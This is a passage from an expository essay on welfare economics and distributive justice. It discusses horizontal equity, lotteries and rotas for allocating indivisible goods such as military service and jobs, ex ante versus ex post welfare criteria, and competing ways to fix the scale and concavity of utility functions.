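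The principle that like people should be in like states must therefore be weakened wherever jobs or homes are indivisible. Requiring equal goods is a poor choice, since it would forbid paying a soldier for the hardship of soldiering. Requiring equal utility allows that compensation, but the Bentham and Nash functions do not generally favour equal utility, however concave utility is in consumption. Maximising the Bentham function makes an extra unit of consumption equally valuable to everyone, which does not generally make people equally well off.

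Economists who study taxation have a related principle called horizontal equity. Richard Musgrave's 1959 version is that "people in equal positions should be treated equally". In 1976 Martin Feldstein proposed a version in terms of utility, in which two people who would be equally well off without taxes should be equally well off with them, and taxes should not change the order of people's utilities.

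Both versions leave difficult cases. Stiglitz imagines two people with the same demand for ice cream. One likes only brown ice cream and the other only white, and the two flavours cost the same to make. If the two people are in equal positions, a higher tax on brown ice cream is unfair, but Musgrave's wording does not settle whether they are. If equal positions are defined by income, an income tax is fair by definition. Feldstein's version has an odd consequence if one flavour becomes slightly more expensive to make. People who prefer that flavour are then worse off before tax, so the government must leave them worse off after tax.

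### Is equal treatment a separate principle?

Stiglitz notes that writers on public finance usually present horizontal equity as a principle in its own right. The opposing view is that equal treatment matters only when and because it raises welfare. Louis Kaplow expressed his doubts about a separate principle in the subtitle of *Horizontal Equity* (1989), "Measures in Search of a Principle". Stiglitz had already objected to indices that trade off horizontal equity against other goals, because they come close to assuming what economists need to explain. He saw no special reason to preserve how people rank before tax.

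The strongest evidence for a separate principle is that the Bentham function permits discrimination by arbitrary traits. Suppose the government in the tax example always charges the high rate to people with dark hair and the low rate to people with light hair. Total utility is the same as under random assignment, and higher than under equal rates. A strict utilitarian therefore has no reason to prefer the random scheme and, as far as the model goes, should prefer either scheme to equal treatment. Most people would find the tax on dark hair unjust, but the sum of utilities does not explain why.

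Stiglitz replies that the principle of horizontal equity does not explain it either. To rule out hair colour but allow differences in income, we need a list of the distinctions a government may make, and the phrase "equal positions" does not supply one. In the tax example, a strict rule also denies both people a gamble that each would prefer to equal rates.

He then offers a utilitarian case for equal treatment that his models leave out. A government allowed to tax identical people differently will attract bribes from those who want the lower rate, and may use taxes to punish unpopular groups or industries. People who did not yet know their place in society might accept a truly random tax, but they could reasonably doubt that it would stay random. Since a constitution may be unable to allow fair distinctions while forbidding unfair ones, forbidding them all may be better.

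On this view, equal treatment is a firm rule, but it is justified only by its effect on welfare. A defender of Musgrave's principle can reply that the tax on dark hair would be wrong even if nobody had taken a bribe. The utilitarian rule also covers less, because it is a reason to limit what governments may do. It would not settle how Ann and Bob should share ten units when one of them has to be the soldier.

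## Equal chances in place of equal outcomes

Ann and Bob cannot both be the civilian, but drawing lots for the job gives them the same chance of getting it. Their prospects are identical before the draw, although their states differ after it. A planner can therefore give like people the same prospects even when putting them in like states is impossible or wasteful.

To compare prospects, we need a utility function that covers risk. If a person has a von Neumann-Morgenstern utility function, they choose whichever of two lotteries gives them the higher expected utility. Assume for now that Ann and Bob share such a function, and that it also measures how well off they are.

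A fair draw gives each person an expected utility equal to the average utility of the places in the draw. If utility is not concave, this can be more than the utility of an average share. With the S-shaped utility function, for example, half a unit for certain has a utility of 0.2, while an even chance of a whole unit or nothing has an expected utility of 0.25. Among all lotteries that give Ann m units on average, the best has expected utility û(m), the value of the concave envelope at m.

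A draw also helps when utility is concave but a job cannot be divided. If the soldier and the civilian get five units each, which maximises the Bentham function, and a fair draw decides who serves, each person has an expected utility of about 1.74. Under the Rawls split, each is guaranteed only 1.68.

If W is symmetric and quasi-concave and the planner applies it to expected utilities, the planner can equalise Ann's and Bob's prospects without lowering welfare, whatever the shape of u. If a coin toss decides whether they swap places in any given arrangement, each expects the average of the two original expected utilities, and symmetry and quasi-concavity ensure that W does not fall. The coin toss averages utilities directly, so u need not be concave. The earlier argument needed concavity because it averaged goods, which could otherwise leave two people with less than their average utility.

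### Judging before and after the draw

That argument applies W to expected utilities, which is only one way to judge a lottery. Mongin and Pivato (2018) distinguish ex ante criteria, which use people's preferences before the uncertainty is resolved, from ex post criteria, which use their preferences afterwards. An ex ante planner calculates each person's expected utility and then applies W, whereas an ex post planner applies W to each possible outcome and then takes the expected value.

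The order makes no difference to the Bentham function, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. It reverses the verdict of the other two functions when Ann and Bob have one unit to share and S-shaped utility:

| | Half a unit each | A fair draw for the whole unit |
|---|---|---|
| Bentham, ex ante or ex post | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Nash, ex ante | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| Nash, ex post | 0.04 | 0 |
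| Rawls, ex ante | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Rawls, ex post | 0.20 | 0 |

The ex post Nash and Rawls functions are zero whoever wins the draw, because the other person gets nothing. Similarly, in the soldier example, the ex post Rawls function ranks a guaranteed 1.68 above a draw that leaves someone with 1.24.

The ex post reading is open to the objection that it can reject an option everyone prefers. Ann and Bob both prefer the draw to half a unit each, but the ex post planner refuses it to protect the loser, who wanted to take part. A defender can reply that people live with actual outcomes rather than expected utilities, and that the planner knows someone will get nothing, even without knowing who.

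The economist Marc Fleurbaey devised a case in which following the ex post view goes against no one's preferences. *Equally-Distributed Equivalent Utility, Ex Post Egalitarianism and Utilitarianism* (Grant, Kajii and colleagues, 2011) describes it roughly as follows. Two people can either toss a coin for an indivisible good or each take a compromise that they value exactly as much as an even chance of the good. If the good is worth 1 and going without is worth 0, the compromise is worth ½. Each person's expected utility is ½ either way, so any ex ante function ranks the two options equally. Someone who dislikes unequal outcomes has a reason to choose the compromise, since the coin toss is certain to produce an unequal outcome.

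Fleurbaey's proposal is to replace each outcome with the utility that would be just as good if everyone had it, and then to take the expected value. For two people, the value of an outcome is

φ⁻¹(½φ(u₁) + ½φ(u₂)),

where φ is an increasing function, and a concave φ expresses aversion to inequality. If φ is the square root, an outcome with utilities of 1 and 0 has the value (½ × 1 + ½ × 0)² = ¼. The coin toss is therefore worth ¼ and the compromise ½.

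The corresponding ex ante method transforms each person's expected utility and adds the results. Grant and colleagues prove that, with at least three people and mild conditions on their preferences, only the plain sum of utilities fits both methods. A planner who cares about inequality must therefore choose whether to count inequality of prospects or inequality of outcomes, at least within these two families.

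### Diamond's objection to the sum

The Bentham function avoids this choice but has a different problem. In 1955 John Harsanyi proved that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if each person's preferences over lotteries follow expected utility theory, society's preferences do too, and society respects unanimous preferences. In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the condition that society's preferences follow expected utility theory.

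Suppose that Ann and Bob want an indivisible good equally. A planner can toss a coin for it or give it to Ann. If the good is worth 1 to whoever gets it, the sum of utilities is 1 in every outcome, so the Bentham function ranks the two procedures equally. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a "fair shake" (quoted in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, 2023).

The disagreement is over the principle that one procedure cannot be better than another if it never produces a better outcome. This principle looks hard to deny. If the coin lands heads, Ann gets the good whether the planner tosses the coin or simply names her. If it lands tails, Bob gets the good under the coin toss and Ann gets it under the other procedure, and these outcomes are equally good because the two people are alike. The principle therefore implies that tossing the coin is no better than naming Ann. To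 agree with Diamond, a planner has to care about something other than how good the outcomes are.

The ex ante Nash and Rawls functions rank the coin toss above naming Ann, as he does. The toss has a value of ¼ under Nash and ½ under Rawls, while naming Ann has a value of zero under both. The ex post versions rank the two procedures equally, since they are zero whoever wins. Aversion to unequal outcomes therefore does not explain why the toss is attractive, because both procedures lead to equally unequal outcomes.

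In *Nonlinear social welfare functions*, Harsanyi (1974) replied to critics who accepted the principle for individual decisions but not for social ones. He argued that welfare economists do not have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality", a phrase from the paper's subtitle.

One awkward consequence of Diamond's view supports Harsanyi. Suppose the coin has landed in Ann's favour but she has not yet received the good. Her expected utility is now 1 and Bob's is 0, so an ex ante planner who starts afresh would prefer to toss again. The same would happen after every toss, so nobody would ever get the good. To stop tossing, the planner has to take into account the chance Bob has already had. This is natural, but it means that present prospects are not all that matters.

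The philosopher John Broome explained what Bob loses when he has no chance. On his account, a claim is a reason to give someone a good because it is owed to them, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. If two people have equal claims to a good that only one can have, giving it to neither would be fair but wasteful. A lottery gives each of them an equal chance, which is a kind of substitute for satisfying their claim. This is less fair than satisfying both claims equally, but fairer than choosing one person without a lottery.

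In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome treats unfairness as a harm to the person who suffers it. Suppose that losing without having had a chance has a utility of −0.1 instead of 0. The utilities then sum to 1 with the coin toss and 0.9 if the planner names Ann, so the Bentham function favours the toss and the example no longer counts against Harsanyi's theorem. This fits the broad definition of a state, since Bob's state now includes how he came to lose.

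One problem with this solution is that expected utility theory rules out very little if any disagreement about lotteries can be treated as a difference between outcomes. Another, more technical problem is that Harsanyi's theorem needs a ranking of every lottery over outcomes, including one that is certain to lead to "Bob loses after a fair toss". A certain result involves no toss, so the description of that lottery contradicts itself. *Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that Diamond's judgement requires a careful description of outcomes, but leaves open at first whether any description can accommodate it without contradiction.

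### Choosing soldiers by lot

Diamond's planner tosses a coin for the sake of fairness, but expected utility alone can also justify a lottery. Bergstrom (1986) shows in *Soldiers of Fortune* that if workers have identical wealth, abilities and preferences, everyone has a higher expected utility with a draft lottery than with a volunteer army.

Taber (2015) derives the result in *The Compensating Differentials Model* for a country that needs a fixed fraction of its people to be soldiers. A volunteer army equalises the utility of soldiers and civilians, but this rarely maximises expected utility, which is highest when an extra unit of consumption adds the same utility in either job.

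The difference is large in the earlier case where soldiering halves the enjoyment of everything a person consumes, so that the soldier's utility is ½√c. With ten units to divide, the two systems compare as follows:

| | Soldier's share | Civilian's share | Soldier's utility | Civilian's utility | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteer army | 8 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Draft by fair lottery | 2 | 8 | 0.71 | 2.83 | 1.77 |

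The lottery takes goods from the person who gets less out of them. It raises expected utility by a quarter, but the soldier ends up with half the utility of a volunteer. Bergstrom shows that people will prefer not to be chosen, even at the best rates of pay, if being a civilian is a normal good, meaning that people would give up more to avoid the army as they became richer.

A government can achieve this without conscripting anyone. Suppose Ann and Bob expect army pay of 8 units and civilian pay of 2, and bet 6 units on a coin toss before choosing their jobs. The winner chooses to be a civilian with 8 units and a utility of 2.83, because being a soldier with 14 units would give a utility of only 1.87. The loser cannot pay the debt from civilian earnings and so joins the army, pays 6 units and keeps 2. The bet is fair, both people gain from it in expectation, and it sorts them into the two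 jobs.

Both schemes depend on the loser abiding by the outcome. A drafted soldier would rather have a volunteer's pay, and someone who has lost six units would rather keep them. The argument for them also depends on people being alike. Adam Smith and most later economists who preferred a professional army stressed that people are good at different things and that soldiers get better with experience, advantages that a random draft wastes.

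*Soldiers of Fortune* extends the argument to the choice of occupation in general. Standard theory assumes that people can mix any two bundles. Bergstrom regards this assumption as a major flaw, because nobody can mix two full-time careers the way they mix bread and butter.

### Lotteries for employment

Richard Rogerson applied the same idea to employment in *Indivisible labor, lotteries and equilibrium* (1988). People in his model are identical and can work either a fixed number of hours or not at all. The best arrangement uses a lottery to decide who works and how much each person consumes.

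Suppose a worker produces eight units and working lowers utility by 2, so someone with c units has a utility of √c − 2 if they work and √c if they don't. If Ann and Bob both work and keep what they make, each has a utility of √8 − 2, or about 0.83. If a fair draw instead picks one of them to work and they share the output equally, each gets four units. The worker's utility is then 0 and the other's is 2, so each has an expected utility of 1 before the draw.

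Ljungqvist and Sargent note in *A Labor Supply Elasticity Accord?* that everyone in Rogerson's model consumes the same amount, because utility from consumption does not depend on whether a person works. People assigned to work by the lottery therefore get no extra goods for it, so those without a job are better off.

*Indivisibilities, lotteries, and sunspot equilibria* (Shell and Wright, 1993) shows that the market outcome without a lottery is Pareto optimal among non-random arrangements, but that a lottery typically raises everyone's expected utility.

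The exception is when work is equivalent to a loss of goods. Suppose a soldier has to spend two units on equipment but otherwise has the same life as a civilian. Out of ten units, the soldier should get six and the civilian four, leaving each with four to enjoy. This equalises both their utilities and the value of an extra unit to each of them, so a lottery would bring no further benefit.

People rarely draw lots for jobs. Ljungqvist and Sargent quote Martin Browning, Lars Peter Hansen and James Heckman, who wrote in 1999 that Rogerson's mechanism "strains credibility" and does not fit individual employment histories. In Shell and Wright's less literal version, people can trade contracts whose terms depend on a "sunspot", the economists' term for a random public event that has no effect on the economy. If everyone agrees on the event, it also coordinates who works, so the scheme can operate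 even in a small group.

Such a market would not necessarily give people equal chances. In Shell and Wright's example, people own fractional claims on an indivisible good. If the random event has a continuous range of outcomes, someone who starts with 30% of a claim ends up with a 30% chance of getting the good. People who are alike but own unequal property would therefore have different chances.

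### Taking turns

A rota can do over time what a lottery does with probabilities. Suppose that three people share two bicycles and that each needs a whole one. Shell and Wright use a table of this form to construct their lotteries:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | bicycle | none | bicycle |
| Bob | bicycle | bicycle | none |
| Cat | none | bicycle | bicycle |

If the columns represent three equally likely outcomes, each person has a two-thirds chance of a bicycle. If they represent three days, each person has a bicycle on two of them. Each person's expected utility in the first case equals their average daily utility in the second.

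The advantage of the rota is that people both start and end up equal. If Ann and Bob have S-shaped utility and take turns to have a whole unit, each averages a utility of 0.25 a day, compared with 0.2 from half a unit every day. The Nash and Rawls functions rank taking turns higher if the planner applies them to these averages, and the planner doesn't have to choose between an ex ante and an ex post reading. A planner who objects to inequality on any single day would still prefer half a unit each.

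Ljungqvist and Sargent replace Rogerson's lotteries with turn-taking. In their model, each person works for part of a lifetime and saves to pay for the rest. In the example above, someone who works for half their life and spreads the earnings evenly always consumes four units and loses an average of 1 in utility from working, so their lifetime utility averages 1, the same as expected utility under the lottery. Ljungqvist and Sargent find that if the interest rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, the fraction of life spent working equals the fraction of people who would work under the lottery. Turn-taking fits ordinary careers and retirement much better than a draw for jobs does.

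In *Microfoundations and Macro Implications of Indivisible Labor*, Mulligan (1999) concludes that some version of a model with divisible labour can reproduce any data on total hours and earnings that a model with indivisible labour generates, and vice versa. Work that is all or nothing on a given day may be quite divisible over a year.

Taking turns works when the situation recurs, little is lost in switching, and a good period can make up for a bad one. It is not equivalent to a lottery for jobs that people get better at the longer they do them. Discounting also favours whoever goes first. If each year counts 5% less than the year before, the person who has the whole unit in the first year gets about 5% more discounted utility than the other over any even number of years. Tossing a coin for the first turn would make their prospects equal again.

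People cannot share some goods by taking turns. Only one of the two people in Dasgupta's boat can survive, so a lottery is the only way to give each an equal chance of living without letting both die.

### The gambles that people would have to like

Suppose that u is a von Neumann-Morgenstern function, and that moving Ann and Bob from the same state z to states x and y raises the sum of their utilities. Then ½u(x) + ½u(y) is greater than u(z), so each of them would choose an even gamble between x and y over z for certain. With S-shaped utility, Ann would bet her half unit against Bob's. In Frankfurt's example, each of the ten people would swap four units of medicine for an 80% chance of five.

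In 1948 Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage suggested that the same person might buy both insurance and lottery tickets because the utility of wealth is concave at low and high levels but convex in between. Yew-Kwang Ng argued in 1965 that indivisible purchases could produce this shape even if people get diminishing satisfaction from everything else.

For example, suppose someone's utility is the square root of what they spend on ordinary goods, plus 1 if they also buy a machine that costs five units. With nine units, their utility is 3 whether or not they buy it. An even bet of two units raises their expected utility to about 3.05, because they buy the machine only if they win. With four units or with 25, they would refuse the same bet. The person with nine units would also pay a fair premium of 0.8 to insure against a 10% chance of losing eight, since insuring raises their expected utility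 from 2.80 to 2.86.

A planner cannot assume that people like such gambles just because a good has a threshold. If Ann would rather keep her half unit than toss a coin for a whole unit, then ½u(0) + ½u(1) is less than u(½), and the sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities is higher when each person gets half a unit than when one person gets it all.

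## What fixes the curvature of a utility function

Ann's choices between gambles restrict how her utility function can curve, but her choices between ordinary bundles of goods leave its curvature almost entirely open. Suppose she and Bob both rank bundles by x·y, where x and y are the amounts of two goods. They would make the same choices if their utility were √(x·y) or log √(x·y), because all three numbers rise and fall together. But the Bentham function does not treat the three alike. Compare an outcome in which Ann has 8 units of each good and Bob has 2 of each with one in which both have 5 of each:

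| Utility | At (8, 8) | At (2, 2) | Sum | At (5, 5) | Sum for two people at (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x·y | 64 | 4 | 68 | 25 | 50 |
| √(x·y) | 8 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| log √(x·y) | 2.08 | 0.69 | 2.77 | 1.61 | 3.22 |

The sum favours the unequal division in the first row, is indifferent in the second and favours equal shares in the third. Nothing that Ann and Bob buy or exchange could show which row is right. The Rawls function favours equal shares in every row, since its ranking depends only on (5, 5) being better than (2, 2).

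Two planners who use different welfare functions can still rank all outcomes the same way if they measure utility on different scales. A planner who uses the Bentham function and adds up log √(x·y) always agrees with one who uses the Nash function and multiplies √(x·y), because multiplying utilities ranks outcomes exactly as adding their logarithms does.

Hosoya's claim about concave utility is therefore meaningful only if something besides choices between sure bundles fixes the scale. The zero and the unit can stay arbitrary, as they are for temperature, because if u is concave, so is au + b for any positive a and any b. Economists call such a scale cardinal. It could come from people's judgements of how much their situations improve, from their choices between gambles, or from a mathematical rule that picks the least curved of the concave scales. Money is another possible scale, but it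 has its own problems.

### Comparing strengths of improvement

In 1936 the mathematician Franz Alt supposed that people can compare changes as well as states. For example, Ann might judge that moving from (2, 2) to (5, 5) is a stronger improvement than moving from (5, 5) to (8, 8). A utility function represents her judgements if it always assigns larger differences in utility to stronger improvements.

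Alt's own list of axioms was long, and some of them followed from others. Lloyd Shapley reduced them to three in 1975 for states that lie along a line, and Hosoya extends that result to states of many kinds, including bundles of several goods. Ann must be able to rank all changes by strength, without cycles, and her ranking must satisfy:

- **Consistency.** State x is at least as good as state y exactly when moving to x from any third state is at least as strong an improvement as moving to y from there.
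- **Crossover.** If the step from y to x is as strong as the step from w to z, then the step from y to w is as strong as the step from x to z, and vice versa.
- **Continuity.** If one improvement is strictly stronger than another, it remains so after small enough changes in the states.

Under the crossover axiom, for example, if moving from a one-room home to a two-room home is as strong an improvement as moving from three rooms to four, then moving from one room to three must be as strong an improvement as moving from two to four. Any utility function whose differences measure strength satisfies this axiom, because u(x) − u(y) = u(z) − u(w) rearranges to u(w) − u(y) = u(z) − u(x).

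Hosoya proves that the three axioms are also enough for a continuous utility function to exist. The proof builds this function from two starting values. Suppose we give (2, 2) a utility of 0 and (8, 8) a utility of 1. Ann names a bundle that divides the improvement between them into two equally strong steps, and this bundle gets ½. Dividing each step again gives bundles with utilities of ¼ and ¾, and so on. Above (8, 8), we can mark off further steps of the same strength. Continuity determines the utilities of the bundles in between. We chose only the two starting numbers, so any two functions that represent Ann's judgements differ at most in their zero and unit.

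Ann's first answer is enough to choose between the three scales in the table. Suppose the bundle she names has s units of each good:

| Ann's answer | Scale that fits | What the Bentham function favours |
|---|---|---|
| s = 4 | log √(x·y) | 5 of each for both people |
| s = 5 | √(x·y) | neither |
| s = 5.83 | x·y | 8 of each for one person and 2 of each for the other |

The construction needs a state halfway between any two states, so Hosoya assumes that a continuous path connects them. A short list of jobs has no such path. Suppose Ann ranks three jobs and says that moving from the middle job to the best is a bigger improvement than moving from the worst to the middle. Utilities of 0, 1 and 3 fit her answers, and so do 0, 1 and 100. If three people like Ann all have the middle job, total utility is 3 on both scales. If two have the worst job and one has the best, total utility is 3 on the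 first scale and 100 on the second. Comparing the sizes of improvements may therefore not settle the Bentham ranking when no continuous path connects the states.

### Gossen's law as a condition on judgements

Where a scale of strengths exists, Ann's judgements also show whether it is concave. Hosoya's generalised version of Gossen's first law requires that for any states x and y with midpoint z, the step from x to z is at least as strong as the step from z to y. In utilities, this says

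u(z) − u(x) ≥ u(y) − u(z).

Adding u(x) + u(z) to both sides and halving turns this into the midpoint concavity inequality, which is equivalent to concavity because u is continuous. The strict version of the law is equivalent to strict concavity in the same way.

On the scale x·y, moving from (2, 2) to (5, 5) adds 21 and moving from (5, 5) to (8, 8) adds 39, so the law fails. On the logarithmic scale, the same steps add 0.92 and 0.47, so the law holds. Both scales describe the same choices between bundles, so whether the law holds depends on how strong Ann finds the improvements, which we can't tell from her purchases.

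We can also use strengths of improvement to tell whether goods are complements, meaning that having more of one makes an extra unit of the other more valuable. On the scale √(x·y), a second unit of butter adds 0.41 for someone with one unit of bread and 0.83 for someone with four. On the logarithmic scale, it adds 0.35 for both. If Ann thinks butter does more for her when she has more bread, the logarithmic scale is wrong for her, although it predicts her purchases correctly.

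The main difficulty is finding out what Ann's judgements are. *Group Preference Aggregation Rules Based on Strength of Preference*, published in *Management Science*, directly asks people to order differences in the strength of their preferences. But answers to such questions are not choices, and critics of Alt's theory complain that it offers no way to estimate utility or reveal it through behaviour.

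Even perfect answers would not show that two people are alike. Ann and Bob could rank all improvements in the same order even if every improvement did twice as much for Bob. The claim about like people assumes that both their rankings and their units of utility match.

### Choices between gambles

An advantage of von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is that choices can reveal it. It exists if Ann's preferences between lotteries satisfy a continuity condition and the independence axiom. Independence means that if she prefers one lottery to another, she still does after both are mixed with the same third lottery in the same proportion. The scale is unique except for its zero and unit. Replacing it with its square root would preserve the ranking of sure bundles but generally change the ranking of lotteries by expected utility, which would then no longer match Ann's preferences.

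We can again tell the three scales apart by asking how many units of each good, for certain, Ann would value as much as an even chance of (2, 2) or (8, 8). An answer of 4 fits log √(x·y), 5 fits √(x·y), and 5.83 fits x·y. The arithmetic is the same as for strengths of improvement, because in both cases the answer is the bundle whose utility is halfway between the utilities of the other two.

But Ann may answer the two questions differently. Suppose she judges (5, 5) to be halfway between (2, 2) and (8, 8), but would accept (4, 4) for certain in place of the gamble. Her utility is then √(x·y) by Alt's method and log √(x·y) by von Neumann and Morgenstern's. The Bentham function ranks the two divisions equally on Alt's scale, but ranks equal shares higher on von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

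Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa argued in 1957 that economists should not interpret von Neumann-Morgenstern utility as measuring how large an improvement is. HET Website's *The Early Debates* likewise says it is misleading to conclude that this utility is cardinal in the sense of measuring preferences. Ann's example shows why this matters for equality. The logarithmic scale favours equal shares because she dislikes risk, but neither division exposes her to any risk. Someone who thinks that welfare depends on how much goods improve people's lives has no obvious reason to count her caution about gambles.

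The objection is weaker when the planner is choosing between lotteries, because whether Ann would prefer a draw for a job to a guaranteed compromise depends on her attitude to risk. The earlier case for lotteries also assumed that the function describing this attitude measures how well off she is, an assumption that Luce and Raiffa reject. Hosoya adds that Alt's scale better suits the basic economic model of markets, because that model contains no lotteries.

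### When the two scales must agree

The two scales may be more closely connected than they seem. Harsanyi's theorem derives a weighted sum of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities from a few conditions on individual and social preferences. Harvey (1999), in *Aggregation of individuals' preference intensities into social preference intensity*, proved a similar theorem for strengths of improvement. Its main condition is that if two changes are equally strong improvements for every individual, they are equally strong for society. If society also respects unanimous preferences, social welfare is a weighted sum of Alt's utilities.

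Hosoya (2023) shows in *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* that if both theorems hold for the same society, everyone's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility must be the same as their Alt utility, apart from the zero and unit.

An example based on Hosoya's shows why. Suppose Ann's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is the square root of her amount of a good, but her Alt utility is the amount itself. Suppose also that a change in Bob's situation raises his von Neumann-Morgenstern utility by 1. With equal weights, Harsanyi's theorem implies that this change is worth as much to society as moving Ann from 0 units to 1, from 1 to 4, or from 4 to 9, since each move raises her square root by 1. By Harvey's theorem, society's ranking must also fit a sum of Alt utilities. Ann's moves add 1, 3 and 5 to that sum, so they cannot all equal the fixed amount that Bob's change adds. The two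 scales therefore cannot differ in this way.

The argument uses nothing specific to gambles or to strengths of improvement. Hosoya notes that a third kind of utility with its own theorem of this type would have to coincide with the other two. This is because society has only one ranking of sure outcomes, and sums of utilities on two differently curved scales cannot both represent it.

For this to follow, at least two people must care about the outcome, and the outcomes must be varied enough that, however we assign one outcome to each person, some single outcome is exactly as good for each person as the one assigned to them. The variety condition holds when people care only about their own bundles, because a single outcome can give each person the bundle they have in their assigned outcome. It does not matter whether there are enough goods to do so. In Hosoya's example where the condition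 fails, two people rank all outcomes the same way. Society can follow their shared ranking, so different scales can produce the same social ranking.

The theorem could be useful to applied economists, who could measure strengths of improvement with a utility function estimated from choices between gambles. But Hosoya finds it paradoxical, because none of the conditions seems to connect risk with strength of improvement. One of them must therefore be stronger than it looks.

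Hosoya, who sides with Amartya Sen in his long dispute with Harsanyi, objects to Harsanyi's condition that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. If Ann's utility is the square root of the amount she receives, she is indifferent between 4 units for certain and an even chance of 1 or 9. If nobody else is affected, society must be indifferent too, so a planner cannot be more cautious on Ann's behalf than she is herself. Harsanyi had said that acting for others demands "higher standards of rationality" than acting for oneself. Hosoya thinks this should normally mean more aversion to risk, which the condition does not allow.

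This diagnosis is open to question. The gamble affects only Ann, so a planner who rejects it as too risky overrules the only person it affects. Harvey's condition, which Hosoya considers weak, is also demanding for anyone who cares about equality. Suppose two changes would each raise Ann's Alt utility by 1, one from 1 to 2 and the other from 5 to 6, while Bob stays at 3. The changes are equally strong for both people, so Harvey's condition makes them equally strong for society. A planner who gives priority to the worse-off would give the first change more weight, because only there does Ann start below Bob. The condition therefore rules out the Nash and Rawls functions on Alt's scale. Someone who wants to keep the two kinds of utility separate could give up Harvey's condition instead of Harsanyi's.

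### The least concave scale

A third way to fix the scale uses only choices between sure bundles. If one concave utility function represents a person's preferences, many do, because applying an increasing concave function to a concave utility function gives another one. In 1976 Gérard Debreu proposed singling out the least concave of them, the one that can be transformed in this way into any of the others. He credits Bruno de Finetti with first asking, in 1949, when preferences have a concave representation (Debreu 1983, *Least concave utility functions*, a reprint of the 1976 article).

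Debreu showed that if preferences have a continuous concave utility function, they have a least concave one, and that it is unique except for its zero and unit. Rockafellar (2022), in *Variational Analysis of Preference Relations and Their Utility Representations*, gives a short proof of uniqueness. If two utility functions are both least concave, each is an increasing concave transformation of the other. The two transformations are inverses, and the inverse of an increasing concave function is convex, so both transformations are concave and convex, which makes them straight lines.

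For Ann and Bob's preferences, the least concave utility function is √(x·y). It is concave, and any other utility function for the same preferences is φ(√(x·y)) for some increasing φ. At a bundle with s units of each good, φ(√(x·y)) equals φ(s). If φ(√(x·y)) is concave everywhere, it is concave along these bundles, so φ is concave.

Hosoya (2011), in *An existence result and a characterization of the least concave utility*, studies homothetic preferences, under which multiplying two bundles by the same number never changes which is better. He proves that, among the utility functions that are zero at the empty bundle, the least concave one is homogeneous of degree one, which means that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. √(x·y) has this property, but x·y does not, because doubling both goods quadruples it.

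On this scale, the Bentham function gives the same total however like people share goods, as long as their bundles have the same proportions, which is why the second row of the first table is a tie. With a single good, the least concave function is just the amount, so all divisions of ten units tie and Bentham's argument for equal wealth no longer holds. Averaging can still raise the sum when proportions differ. If Ann has (8, 2) and Bob has (2, 8), each has a utility of 4, and moving both to (5, 5) raises each utility to 5.

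Rockafellar concludes that when a least concave scale exists, economists can essentially rely on cardinal utility. But a rule that selects a unique scale does not show that differences on that scale measure anything. Debreu's rule considers only concave functions, so using it to show that utility is concave would be circular. If Ann's judgements of how strongly she prefers one bundle to another follow x·y, the least concave scale misrepresents them, even if it accurately describes what she buys.

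The least concave scale is more useful to a planner who is confident that the right scale is concave but doesn't know which one it is. If averaging two like people's states raises the sum on the least concave scale, it raises the sum on every other concave scale for the same preferences, because those scales only add concavity. The planner can therefore approve the move from (8, 2) and (2, 8) to (5, 5) without knowing anything about gambles or strengths of improvement. For (8, 8) and (2, 2), averaging leaves the sum unchanged on the least concave scale. It therefore doesn't lower the sum on any concave scale, but whether it raises the sum depends on which scale is right.

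The least concave scale can also describe attitudes to risk. If Ann's von Neumann-Morgenstern utility is concave, it is φ(√(x·y)) for some concave φ, and the curvature of φ shows how much more cautious she is than her preferences between sure bundles require. If φ is linear, she is indifferent between (5, 5) and an even chance of (2, 2) or (8, 8). Kannai, Selden and Kang (2015) use a "Debreu decomposition" of this kind to study risk neutrality.

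### Preferences with no concave scale

Some convex preferences have no concave utility function. Werner Fenchel gave an example in the 1950s, y + √(x + y²), whose indifference curves are straight lines that are not parallel. Schummer (1998), in *A Pedagogical Example of Non-concavifiable Preferences*, explains why such lines can rule out a concave utility function, using an example in which they all point towards a single bundle.

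In a similar example, suppose that Ann and Bob both rank bundles (x, y) by the index x/(2 − y), where y is between 0 and 1. Each indifference curve is a straight line, so an average of two bundles is never worse than the worse of them. If Ann has (4, 0) and Bob has (8, 1), their indices are 2 and 8. If each instead gets the average bundle, (6, ½), both indices are 4. If utility equals the index, averaging therefore lowers the sum of utilities from 10 to 8.

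A more concave scale can correct this for one pair of bundles. Taking the logarithm of the index produces a tie, because 2 × 8 = 4 × 4. But if Bob has (3, 1) instead, the indices are 2 and 3, and the midpoint has an index of about 2.33. Giving both people the midpoint lowers the sum of logarithms from 1.79 to 1.69.

No other scale works for every pair. When the worse-off person has none of the second good and the better-off person has one unit, the midpoint's index is a third of the way between theirs. A concave utility function would have to make at least half of its rise in that first third, however small the gap between the two people. But a smooth function is nearly straight over a small enough gap, so it makes only about a third of its rise in the first third. Schummer's argument also covers functions that are not smooth. Repeating the comparison over smaller and smaller gaps shows that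 the slope would have to be infinite at every point, which is impossible for a concave function.

Under the Bentham function, therefore, some pair of states has a higher total utility than two people at the midpoint, whatever Ann and Bob say about gambles or strengths of improvement. The Nash function has the same problem, because it adds the logarithms of utilities, which are another scale for the same preferences. The same reasoning applies to every other function in the power family. Averaging is sure not to lower social welfare only under the Rawls function, for which quasi-concave utility is enough.

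Schummer also constructs smooth, strictly convex preferences with no concave scale, so the problem can arise without straight indifference lines. Along one budget line, two equally good bundles lie on either side of the best one. As the person moves towards the best bundle, utility rises at an ordinary rate from one of them but starts out flat from the other. Rescaling utility to make the flat side steep enough for concavity makes the other side infinitely steep.

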